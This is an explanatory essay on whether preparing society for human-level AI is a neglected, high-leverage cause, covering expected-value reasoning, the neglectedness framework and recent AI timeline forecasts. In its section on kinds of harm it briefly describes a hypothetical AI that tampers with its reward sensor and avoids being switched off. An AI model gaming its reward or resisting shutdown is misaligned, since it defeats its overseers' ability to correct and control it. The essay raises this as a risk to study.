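# Why managing the social impact of human-level AI may be a neglected, high-leverage cause

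## What the argument claims and where it came from

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at comparable quality and cost. Since the mid-2010s, some philanthropists, researchers and career advisers have argued that preparing society for such AI is one of the best uses of an altruist's money or time. Most of them are close to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. The social impacts they worry about include economic and political upheaval, as well as catastrophe from accident or misuse.

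According to the argument, machines that can do most human work may arrive within a few decades, and they may change the world about as much as farming or steam power did, in far less time. The change could turn out very well or very badly, and preparation would help. But companies want profits, politicians want to win the next election, and academics get little credit for working on the subject, so all of them prepare less than would be good for everyone. This leaves important work undone, and a person who takes it up can achieve more than they could in a crowded field.

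### The premises

No single text sets out the whole argument, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction. It draws on Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the early pages of AI Impacts (a research project on the future of AI), and 2014 essays by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. It also draws on later versions of the argument, such as *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity.

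1. Human-level AI may arrive soon enough to matter for decisions today, and may change society abruptly.
2. The change is likely enough to go badly if nobody manages it, and management would improve it.
3. Actors with ordinary motives will do too little of the managing.
4. There is useful work to do now.
5. Either (a) the effects of that work last for a very long time, or (b) they are large enough to justify it without lasting.

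The conclusion is that the problem offers unusually high leverage, meaning the expected good done by one more unit of money or work.

"May" and "likely enough" are deliberate. The argument rests on expected value: multiply the good in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. Compare two grants:

- Grant A is certain to save 10 lives: 1 × 10 = 10 expected lives.
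- Grant B has one chance in 1,000 of saving 100,000 lives: 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 expected lives.

By this calculation, Grant B is ten times as good as Grant A, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that even a 10% chance of a rapid transformation would be reason enough to prepare for one. Someone who would still pick Grant A disagrees with the argument's reasoning, regardless of the facts about AI.

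The conclusion follows only if all of the first four premises hold. If human-level AI is two centuries off, people living nearer the time will know much more about it and can prepare better than anyone can now. If it comes soon but society absorbs it over several generations, governments and firms can deal with each problem as it appears. Grace (2015) wrote, when introducing her project in *The AI Impacts Blog*, that having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, and that a transition that takes a week is very different from one that takes a decade.

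Premise 2 is false if the change will go well whatever anyone does, or if it will go badly whatever anyone does, because extra help would then make no difference.

Premise 3 depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If companies and governments would do the work anyway, an altruist who does it first has mostly just saved them money, however important the problem is. If premise 4 is false, it makes sense to keep the money until there is something to spend it on.

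The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, because other arguments may support it. 80,000 Hours points out that criminals could use AI to design a biological weapon even if AI never automated much labour. Grace (2022) argues that working on AI risk for a while could be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be small. Her reason is that so many capable people now work on it, and proof that it was small would free them to work on real problems.

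Premise 5 differs in that only one of its two versions has to hold. Version (a) rests on lock-in, an outcome that lasts a very long time and is hard to reverse. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent dictatorship would be another. This version appeals to people who hold longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a chief moral consideration today. Version (b) doesn't depend on that view. If the transition (the period in which society moves from relying on human labour and judgement to relying largely on AI) affects billions of people now alive, a slight improvement could bring enough benefit within their lifetimes to justify the work. But (b) depends more heavily on the other premises. Because it doesn't count benefits to the distant future, the probability of harm has to be higher, or the work has to reduce it by more.

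Altruists also differ over what they count as good. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that readers who care most about reducing suffering should also put AI first, because some AI futures could contain a great deal of it. Vinding (2018) rejected that conclusion in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He disputed some of the empirical claims and thought that supporters had not looked hard enough at opportunity cost, the good they could have done elsewhere. The second objection identifies a real gap, because premises 1 to 5 give reasons to expect high leverage but don't compare AI with other causes, which is necessary to show that it is the *best* one.

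### Human-level AI and transformative AI

AI Impacts (2014) noted that people use "human-level" to mean either a machine that can do a person's work at any cost or one that can do it for about what the person costs. A system that needed ten billion dollars a year to replace one employee would be human-level only in the first sense. It might still acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction, but it would not put anyone out of a job. Effects on the labour market and economic growth depend on machines being affordable, so the definition should include comparable cost.

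The term is also slightly misleading about ability. A machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill will in practice be far better at many of them, so the first human-level system would look superhuman in some areas. AI Impacts warned that some predicted effects may therefore arrive before any system strictly meets the definition.

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

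- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a change of that size.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Human-level AI would probably be transformative, though Karnofsky did not call that certain. But the kind of change that premise 1 describes could also happen without a machine that matches people in every area. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it were useless at most jobs.

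It is often unclear how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. *Defining and unpacking transformative AI* found that some writers apply the term to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve it for something on the scale of farming or industrialisation. Open Philanthropy, the funder behind the term, meant the larger kind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the transition after the Industrial Revolution dwarfed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. A change on the scale of electricity is easy to believe in, but it gives much less reason to fear a catastrophe or a permanent loss. Someone who accepts premise 1 in the smaller sense and the later premises in the larger one has therefore accepted claims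 about two different things.

### Three kinds of harm

The kind of risk discussed in most detail is accident, or loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend and they cannot easily stop it. Karnofsky explained the mechanism with a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games by maximising its score, which it received as a "reward" signal. A much more capable system, acting in the real world, might alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, then avoid being switched off. This would correctly solve the problem as the programmers wrote it. Testing might not reveal the behaviour, because the system would need considerable ability and plenty of real-world data to discover it.

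In cases of misuse, the system does something terrible because its user wants it to. Karnofsky had authoritarian rulers and terrorists in mind. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) added that nuclear deterrence could become less stable if one country merely expected another to hand much of its military strategy to a superior AI. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the project and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

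Structural harm comes from many ordinary decisions that together shift work, wealth and power, even if no system malfunctions and no one intends harm. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a stark version in which firms first stop hiring entry-level workers and then lay off increasingly senior staff. As machines become more important to production than people, today's distribution of power could become permanent, leaving no way for anyone to improve their position.

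The three kinds of harm overlap in practice. 80,000 Hours observes that an AI system could disempower people more easily if businesses had already placed it in crucial roles, and that a small group with a vast AI workforce would need far less cooperation from everyone else to seize power. The three are still worth distinguishing, because a premise can hold for one kind of harm and fail for another. For example, a company has a commercial reason to keep its own product under control but little reason to worry about wages in other industries.

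### From ranking causes to ranking AI

AI Impacts grew out of an attempt to compare causes in general. In March 2014 Katja Grace, then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, recorded an email exchange in which Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, argued for studying which problems most deserve help (*Conversation with Paul Christiano on cause prioritization research*, 2014). Grace and Christiano had an experimental project to rank philanthropic causes through structured argument and repeated discussion. AI Impacts says they turned to AI when they saw that many decisions, including their own, depended on considerations that people had done little to research or document. They also replaced the structured arguments, which had proved fragile, with a web of linked pages.

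In January 2015, Grace presented whether AI should come first as a question for the project's research to inform, rather than as a conclusion it started from. The founding list of topics at AI Impacts reads much like a list of premises still to check: how much notice society would get of disruptive change, what the economic effects would be, and whether choices made now can affect long-term outcomes at all. By May, Grace (2015) was asking for donations using a smaller version of the argument that concerned only forecasting: AI is very important, forecasting it is neglected, and cheap, tractable projects could improve the forecasts.

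By then, larger funders were taking an interest. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, published a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, done with limited staff time and less checking than usual. It chose the subject because the stakes were high and philanthropists were apparently paying it little attention. It found that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants and that the two best-known institutes in the area each had a budget of about $1 million a year. It also looked for good arguments against preparing, approached senior computer scientists, and was largely unconvinced by what it found. Unemployment caused by technology appeared only in a list of concerns that GiveWell had "not examined closely".

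### Karnofsky's case in 2016

The following year Karnofsky, who led the work, announced that AI risk would be a major priority, and committed more senior staff time to it than to any other area. He judged it by the same three criteria as every other cause. Importance is how much good would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives, or will receive without the altruist's help. With suitable definitions, multiplying the three gives leverage.

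On importance, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1% or more. He based these judgements mainly on long conversations with three junior researchers who were also friends, a group he admitted was unrepresentative, and found the expert surveys and hardware trends of little use. Forecasts of when it will arrive have since moved earlier, and 80,000 Hours now calls AI that rivals people at almost all cognitive tasks "surprisingly plausible" within a decade.

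Karnofsky expected the technology's consequences to be good on balance, with better medical diagnosis, fewer road accidents, cleaner energy and faster science. He thought a globally catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, since people would take steps to prevent one. His case rested on the stakes, which he judged larger than those of any American policy issue his organisation had taken on, even after discounting for the 90% chance that nothing transformative would happen in time. He also could not think of another development as likely to transform the world on that timescale with so wide a gap between its best and worst outcomes.

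He thought the cause was neglected even though AI research had plenty of money and talent. Few people in the field worked on risk, the specialist organisations had little contact with mainstream researchers, and he knew of no large private funder besides Musk. He was not certain, because well-funded laboratories had expressed interest and might end up doing all the useful work themselves.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that future AI would differ so much from the AI of 2016 that early technical work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because transformative AI might be only 20 years away and because conversations had turned up concrete problems that researchers could start on at once. Even if those projects came to nothing, they would at least train people for later. He also listed ways to do harm, above all by encouraging exaggerated press coverage,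 which could provoke premature regulation, and he acknowledged that he and his advisers might be talking in an echo chamber.

Karnofsky ranked accident and misuse first and tentatively placed economic disruption below them, for three reasons. He expected disruption to come gradually, leaving time to respond. He thought its potential damage was less extreme and unlikely to amount to a global catastrophe. He also believed it was already getting somewhat more attention from others. For economic disruption, each reason contradicts part of a premise: the abruptness in premise 1, the scale in premise 5 and the neglect in premise 3. These reasons are forecasts, and the ranking depends heavily on the first, because a labour market that changed within a few years would leave little time to respond. Karnofsky said that the ranking "could easily change".

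His own list of concerns did grow. *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes, includes a social safety net suited to high and lasting unemployment among the policies society might want in place before transformative AI arrives. *The case for AI adaptation* goes further and argues for work on economic and political systems that can withstand the disruption, though it acknowledges that this may matter less than making AI safe. It borrows its central term, "adaptation", from climate policy.

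## How neglect can raise the value of extra help

Multiplying Karnofsky's three criteria gives leverage only if each is measured in the right units. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them this way, though it calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". It defines neglectedness as the proportion by which one extra dollar increases the resources a problem already receives.

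| Factor | Units |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

In the product, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, which is leverage.

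Suppose a disease causes the loss of 1 million years of healthy life worldwide, so solving 1% of it would save 10,000 years. Suppose also that the world spends $10 million on it, and that a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.05% of it. One extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001%, so it would save 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.005 years of healthy life, or one year for every $200. If the world already spent $1 billion and the other assumptions stayed the same, saving one year would cost $20,000.

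The formula doesn't show whether the other two numbers would stay the same when neglectedness changes. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, objects that the middle terms cancel, so one could replace them with a count of fictional dragons and the equation would still balance. That is correct, because the formula is true by definition. 80,000 Hours splits leverage into three parts only because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The claim that neglect matters is a separate claim about the world, namely that a 1% increase in resources solves about as much of a problem when few people are working on it as when many are.

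### Logarithmic returns

The usual reason for thinking that neglect raises the value of extra help is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money has to go to worse ones. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, for example, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pay for it, so 80,000 Hours thinks it less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

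Returns can diminish quickly or slowly. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources achieves the same amount. If R is the total resources and k is a constant, then:

- benefit = k ln R, plus a constant
- benefit of one more dollar = k/R

The second line is the derivative of the first. k combines importance and tractability, and it doesn't change as the field grows. Growing the field from $10 million to $20 million therefore does as much good as growing it from $1 billion to $2 billion, which costs 100 times as much.

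Suppose that each doubling of spending on some risk removes one percentage point of it. These figures are invented:

| The field already spends | An extra $1 million removes | Price of a whole point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.14 points | $10 million |
| $100 million | 0.014 points | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 0.0014 points | $1 billion |

The same $1 million gift achieves about 95 times as much in the smallest field as in the largest. The ratio is slightly below 100 because the gift is a tenth of the smallest field's budget, so returns there fall noticeably as the donor spends it.

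Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) reached nearly the same formula by another route in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which values research on problems when nobody knows how hard they are. In his model, a further dollar is worth kB/z, where k is tractability, B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and z is the money spent so far. He had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound.

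We divide by z because we don't know how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt imagined a problem that stays wholly unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, and then is solved. Suppose the threshold is somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Going from $1 million to $10 million then buys a 25% chance of success for $9 million, while going from $1 billion to $10 billion buys the same chance for $9 billion. Past failure narrows this gap a little, because a field that has spent $1 billion without success has ruled out the lower thresholds. With these invented numbers, an extra dollar at $1 billion is worth about 250 times less than one at $1 million, instead of 1,000 times less.

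A field with many separate problems can behave in the same way. Cotton-Barratt assumed that problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers at each level, and that harder problems are no more valuable on average. Suppose researchers start with the easiest ten problems, which cost $1 million each, or $10 million in total. The next ten, at $10 million each, cost $100 million and do no more good. He got roughly similar curves when he assumed that researchers always choose the best value for money, or that they know nothing and work on everything at once.

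There is some evidence for this from science. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate even though the resources going into science grow exponentially. We would expect this pattern if returns are logarithmic. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that other causes may contribute.

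The evidence is weaker for young fields, which matters for AI. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. If benefit grows with the square root of R, a field with 100 times less money offers 10 times more benefit per dollar. That is still a large advantage, but much smaller than the one in the table. It is also unclear whether the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

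If returns are logarithmic, neglectedness tends to matter more than tractability in comparing causes, partly because problems differ more in how much money they get than in how quickly money solves them. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem that might need 10,000 times the money spent so far is only half as tractable as one that might need 100 times as much, other things being equal. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar argument. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. By contrast, the spending levels on 80,000 Hours' scoring table run from $100,000 to $100 billion a year, a millionfold range.

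### Fields too small to achieve anything

Some work has to reach a minimum size before it does any good. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) gave examples from animal welfare, such as fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. He had once counted it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on these problems, but he came to see a disadvantage too, because whoever starts must build up the knowledge from nothing and probably start a new organisation in which everyone is a beginner. A reply to his piece added that the size of the donation therefore matters. A small donor may pay for part of the set-up and achieve nothing, while a large donor gets past the set-up to the stage where returns are good.

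*Against neglectedness* makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that some problems, such as eradicating a disease or making AI "friendly", yield almost no benefit until the last piece of work is finished. If the job takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, whether it comes first or last. But this defeats the argument from neglect only when people know roughly how much work the job needs. If they don't, Cotton-Barratt's threshold model applies, and an early dollar is more likely than a later one to be the dollar that completes the job. Nobody knows within a factor of ten how much work it would take to make very capable AI safe, so the threshold model seems to fit that problem better. It fits less well for a new government inspectorate, because someone could estimate the minimum staff it needs.

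Returns can also rise because people's efforts reinforce each other. *Neglectedness is overrated* gives the example of a demonstration, which can become more powerful with each additional protester. Donny Feng argues that many areas follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress, then rapid growth, then a plateau. His main example is solar power, which dominated the record $386 billion invested in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. He thinks a rule that favours neglected areas would wrongly send money to geothermal energy instead.

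The solar example is ambiguous. Solar costs fall by a roughly fixed percentage each time production doubles, a pattern Cotton-Barratt derives from logarithmic returns. A dollar therefore lowers the price by less as the industry grows, although more buyers benefit from each reduction. Political campaigns are a better example, because a campaign that narrowly fails to pass a law may achieve nothing. A donor who wants new AI legislation could reasonably prefer a campaign that already has many supporters.

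### Problems that people neglect for good reason

Cotton-Barratt's model includes the probability that some amount of money could solve the problem. Judged by neglect alone, defence against vampires would be the best cause in the world, because nobody funds it. For a perpetual motion machine, the probability of success is close to zero, so another dollar is worth almost nothing. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but the first few million dollars have no real chance of achieving it, so logarithmic returns don't describe the early spending.

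The formula breaks down at zero spending. *Against neglectedness* notes that any work on an untouched problem is an infinite percentage increase, which leaves tractability undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already gets at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Low spending can also be evidence that a problem is less tractable. If all other donors shared the altruist's values and knowledge, they would move money to the best opportunities until an extra dollar did equal good everywhere. Some causes would still get far less than others, but only because they were less important or less tractable, and giving to the least-funded one would do no more good than giving to any other. Real donors aren't so well informed, but most know something. When they avoid a cause, an altruist should consider it at least slightly less tractable.

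That inference is weakest when others neglect a problem because they don't value the result. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about a group X times as much as the average person does should expect helping that group to have X times as much impact by their own standards. Its main example is future generations. The low spending on managing AI's social impact in the mid-2010s could just as easily mean that the danger was imaginary as that governments were short-sighted.

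### Money that arrives later, and money that moves

Someone will usually solve a solvable problem eventually, so extra money mostly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt showed that the gain depends on how much the field is spending when the solution arrives, not on how much it is spending now. Suppose a donor gives $1 million today and researchers finish in 2040. If the field is then spending $10 million a year, the donation lets them finish about five weeks sooner. If it is spending $1 billion a year, they finish about nine hours sooner.

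The calculation changes if there is a deadline, as there may be with AI. A method for controlling a dangerous system is of little use after the system has escaped. The value of extra money then depends on the total that people will have spent by the deadline. If a field has $10 million today and another $1 billion will arrive in time, the donor should treat it as a billion-dollar field and use the bottom row of the table. The exception is early work that later money can't replace, such as training people who will be needed at short notice.

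80,000 Hours says it has no general way of accounting for future effort, beyond avoiding extreme scores and considering where resources are heading. Any ranking of causes therefore applies only to the time it was made. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* suggests that AI risk might have been the best use of a dollar in 2013 but a worse one after OpenAI brought new funding.

Other donors may also react to the gift. Cotton-Barratt assumed for simplicity that they wouldn't, but he thought it could lead them to give more or less. A gift might attract others by showing that the area is worthwhile. But in the long run, other funders might notice that the best projects already have money and give less. Feng thinks that a gift to a little-known area is more likely to attract new donors, while a gift to a well-funded one is more likely to duplicate what other donors would have done.

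Suppose an altruist gives $1 million to a research centre, and a foundation responds by withdrawing $700,000 and spending it on a project that does a quarter as much good per dollar. The centre gains $300,000, and the other project does as much good as $175,000 would have done at the centre, so the gift is worth $475,000, less than half of what the altruist expected. If the other project were just as good, the gift would keep its full value, so this displacement matters only to the extent that the altruist has better judgement than the foundation or different values. It is a particular worry in a field with one dominant funder, because that funder can easily see other people's grants and adjust its own.

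### What counts as the cause

The measured size of R depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than "global health" because global health includes less promising work. *Everything is neglected* argues that nearly any cause looks underfunded compared with what it "should" receive, so donors should compare it with the alternatives they are considering.

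Dividing a problem into smaller parts doesn't make the parts more neglected in any useful sense. If it is split into ten equal parts, each gets a tenth of the money, but solving each also does a tenth of the good, so an extra dollar achieves as much as before. Dividing helps only when money is spread unevenly. Suppose a $1 billion field spends $990 million on keeping AI systems under control and $10 million on preparing for job losses, and the two are equally important and tractable. An extra dollar then does 99 times as much good when spent on job losses. Someone who looked only at the field's total budget would miss this, and someone could equally misuse the small budget for job losses to raise money for another control laboratory.

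People sometimes work on a problem without meaning to. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that few researchers study the causes of ageing directly, but much of biomedicine contributes to understanding them. Similarly, an AI company that makes its product more obedient in order to sell it contributes indirectly to managing AI's impact. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such work out of R and lowers tractability instead, because the companies will already have tried many of the promising ideas. Counting the work in R is also valid, but a donor who does neither will overestimate leverage.

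R also combines money and people, though a field can have plenty of one and little of the other. Replying to *Against neglectedness*, a member of 80,000 Hours suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of money times the square root of people. Substituting this into the logarithmic formula gives benefit = ½k ln(money) + ½k ln(people), so the value of one more worker depends only on how many workers there are. A donor and someone choosing a career could therefore disagree about whether the same field is neglected and both be right.

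### Choosing causes and choosing grants

Dickens (2016, *Evaluation Frameworks*) objected that people fund particular solutions, such as deworming tablets or lobbying for an immigration bill, rather than causes. He thought the three factors were useful for a first look at a cause, but said that anyone who can estimate a project's effect directly should do that instead. For one of his own donations, he had looked at what the charity had achieved, how strong the evidence was, and whether new money would do as much as past money had.

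In a reply, 80,000 Hours mostly agreed about projects with a track record but defended choosing causes first when a donor is funding something new. Donors give to organisations, which change their plans, so it helps if the neighbouring opportunities are good too. A donor who stays in one area also learns enough to choose better. Another reader suggested applying the three factors to the best project in each cause, since one excellent, overlooked project can justify working in an otherwise unpromising area.

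Much of the work on AI in 2016 was new and little of it had a track record, so the reply is somewhat persuasive in that case. But Dickens is still right that a field can be short of money while a particular grant in it is a bad one. The estimates are also easy to skew. 80,000 Hours calls tractability the hardest factor to score, and usually relies on judgement for problems that need new techniques. *ITN 201*, a guide to rough estimates of this kind, warns that they often just restate the author's existing opinion in numbers.

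### When low spending implies high leverage

Write I for importance, T for tractability and R for resources, so that leverage is I × T ÷ R. If cause A gets less money than cause B, an extra dollar does more good in A exactly when:

(I × T for A) ÷ (I × T for B) > (R for A) ÷ (R for B)

If cause A gets a twentieth of the money that cause B gets, an extra dollar does more good in A as long as A's importance times its tractability is more than a twentieth of B's. If it is less than that, B is the better choice despite being more crowded. Cotton-Barratt made a rough estimate for nuclear fusion, assuming spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it had so far. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22 of benefit per dollar, even though the field is already well funded.

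The inequality gives the right answer only if the numbers in it describe what the extra dollar will actually do:

- R includes later and indirect effort that will bear on the problem in time, unless T already allows for it.
- T is the tractability at the field's present size. If the field hasn't yet covered its set-up costs, the extra help must be large enough to cover them.
- I and T already allow for whatever other people's lack of interest reveals about the problem.
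- Other funders don't withdraw enough money in response to reverse the result.
- The dollar goes to a project at least as good as the ones that T assumes.

80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people are working on the most important problems from AI. This estimate is evidence about R, but not about I or T.

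## How likely and how abrupt the transition is

The first premise combines two claims: human-level AI may arrive soon, and society may then change abruptly. Either could be true without the other.

The speed of the transition matters in its own right. If machines take over half the jobs in a country over 50 years, 1% of the jobs disappear each year. People work for about 45 years, so roughly 2% of workers retire each year, and employers could shed the jobs without dismissing anyone. Young people would need different work, but schools would have decades to change what they teach. If the same change takes three years, only about 7% of workers retire in that time, and more than 40% need new work at almost the same time. A government that takes five years to design and pass a new kind of unemployment insurance could revise it several times during the 50-year transition, but the three-year transition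 would be over before the first version passed.

### Forecasts of when

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires more ability than "human-level AI" but allows a higher cost.

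The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Multiplying by 80% gives rough probabilities without the condition:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, AGI doesn't become more likely than not until the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

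The institute also asked how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. They apparently thought a change at least as big as agriculture was more likely by 2040 than AGI was by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but the result makes sense if AI can be transformative without matching people at everything.

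Other definitions give very different dates. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but to qualify, a system only has to do well enough on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that this test is too weak to tell us much about AI's effects. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as any system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. In that poll, 22% said AGI had already arrived, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

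People who run AI companies tend to give early dates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he had cut that to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His standard for AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and in April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the things still missing. He has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention, which is a reason to discount his dates somewhat.

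That discount should probably be small. In October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. His results are a reason to move the institute's dates earlier, though 18 months of progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about the 2050s.

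### What METR's time horizons measure

One of the best-known measures of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 80%. The model may take far less time than the person did.

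When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, which was already more than four-fifths of the expected rise. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

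An AI with an eight-hour horizon could not necessarily do a day's work in every job. The horizon is measured only on software tasks, and most jobs involve things that are harder to score, such as calming an angry customer or knowing which colleague to ask. A success rate of 80% is also low for unsupervised work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a ten-step project only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), unless someone caught its mistakes.

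Even for programming, nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had used the measure to predict when the "automated coder" would arrive, the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August 2026 the group acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. Researchers also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can greatly change the predicted date.

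### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Software development matters more here than most occupations because AI companies use it to build AI. If AI improves the research that produces the next AI, progress could speed itself up, a process called recursive self-improvement. The transition could then be abrupt even after years of steady progress.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain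 this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People may exaggerate in such surveys, but even an accurate figure would not necessarily mean that research went 12 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that faster coding speeds up research by much less when other work is the bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes them 12 times as fast at it. A project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the speed, so AI would have to take over the other half of the work as well for research to go much faster.

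Outsiders can't check much of METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for acceleration also depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. He also said METR had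 concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

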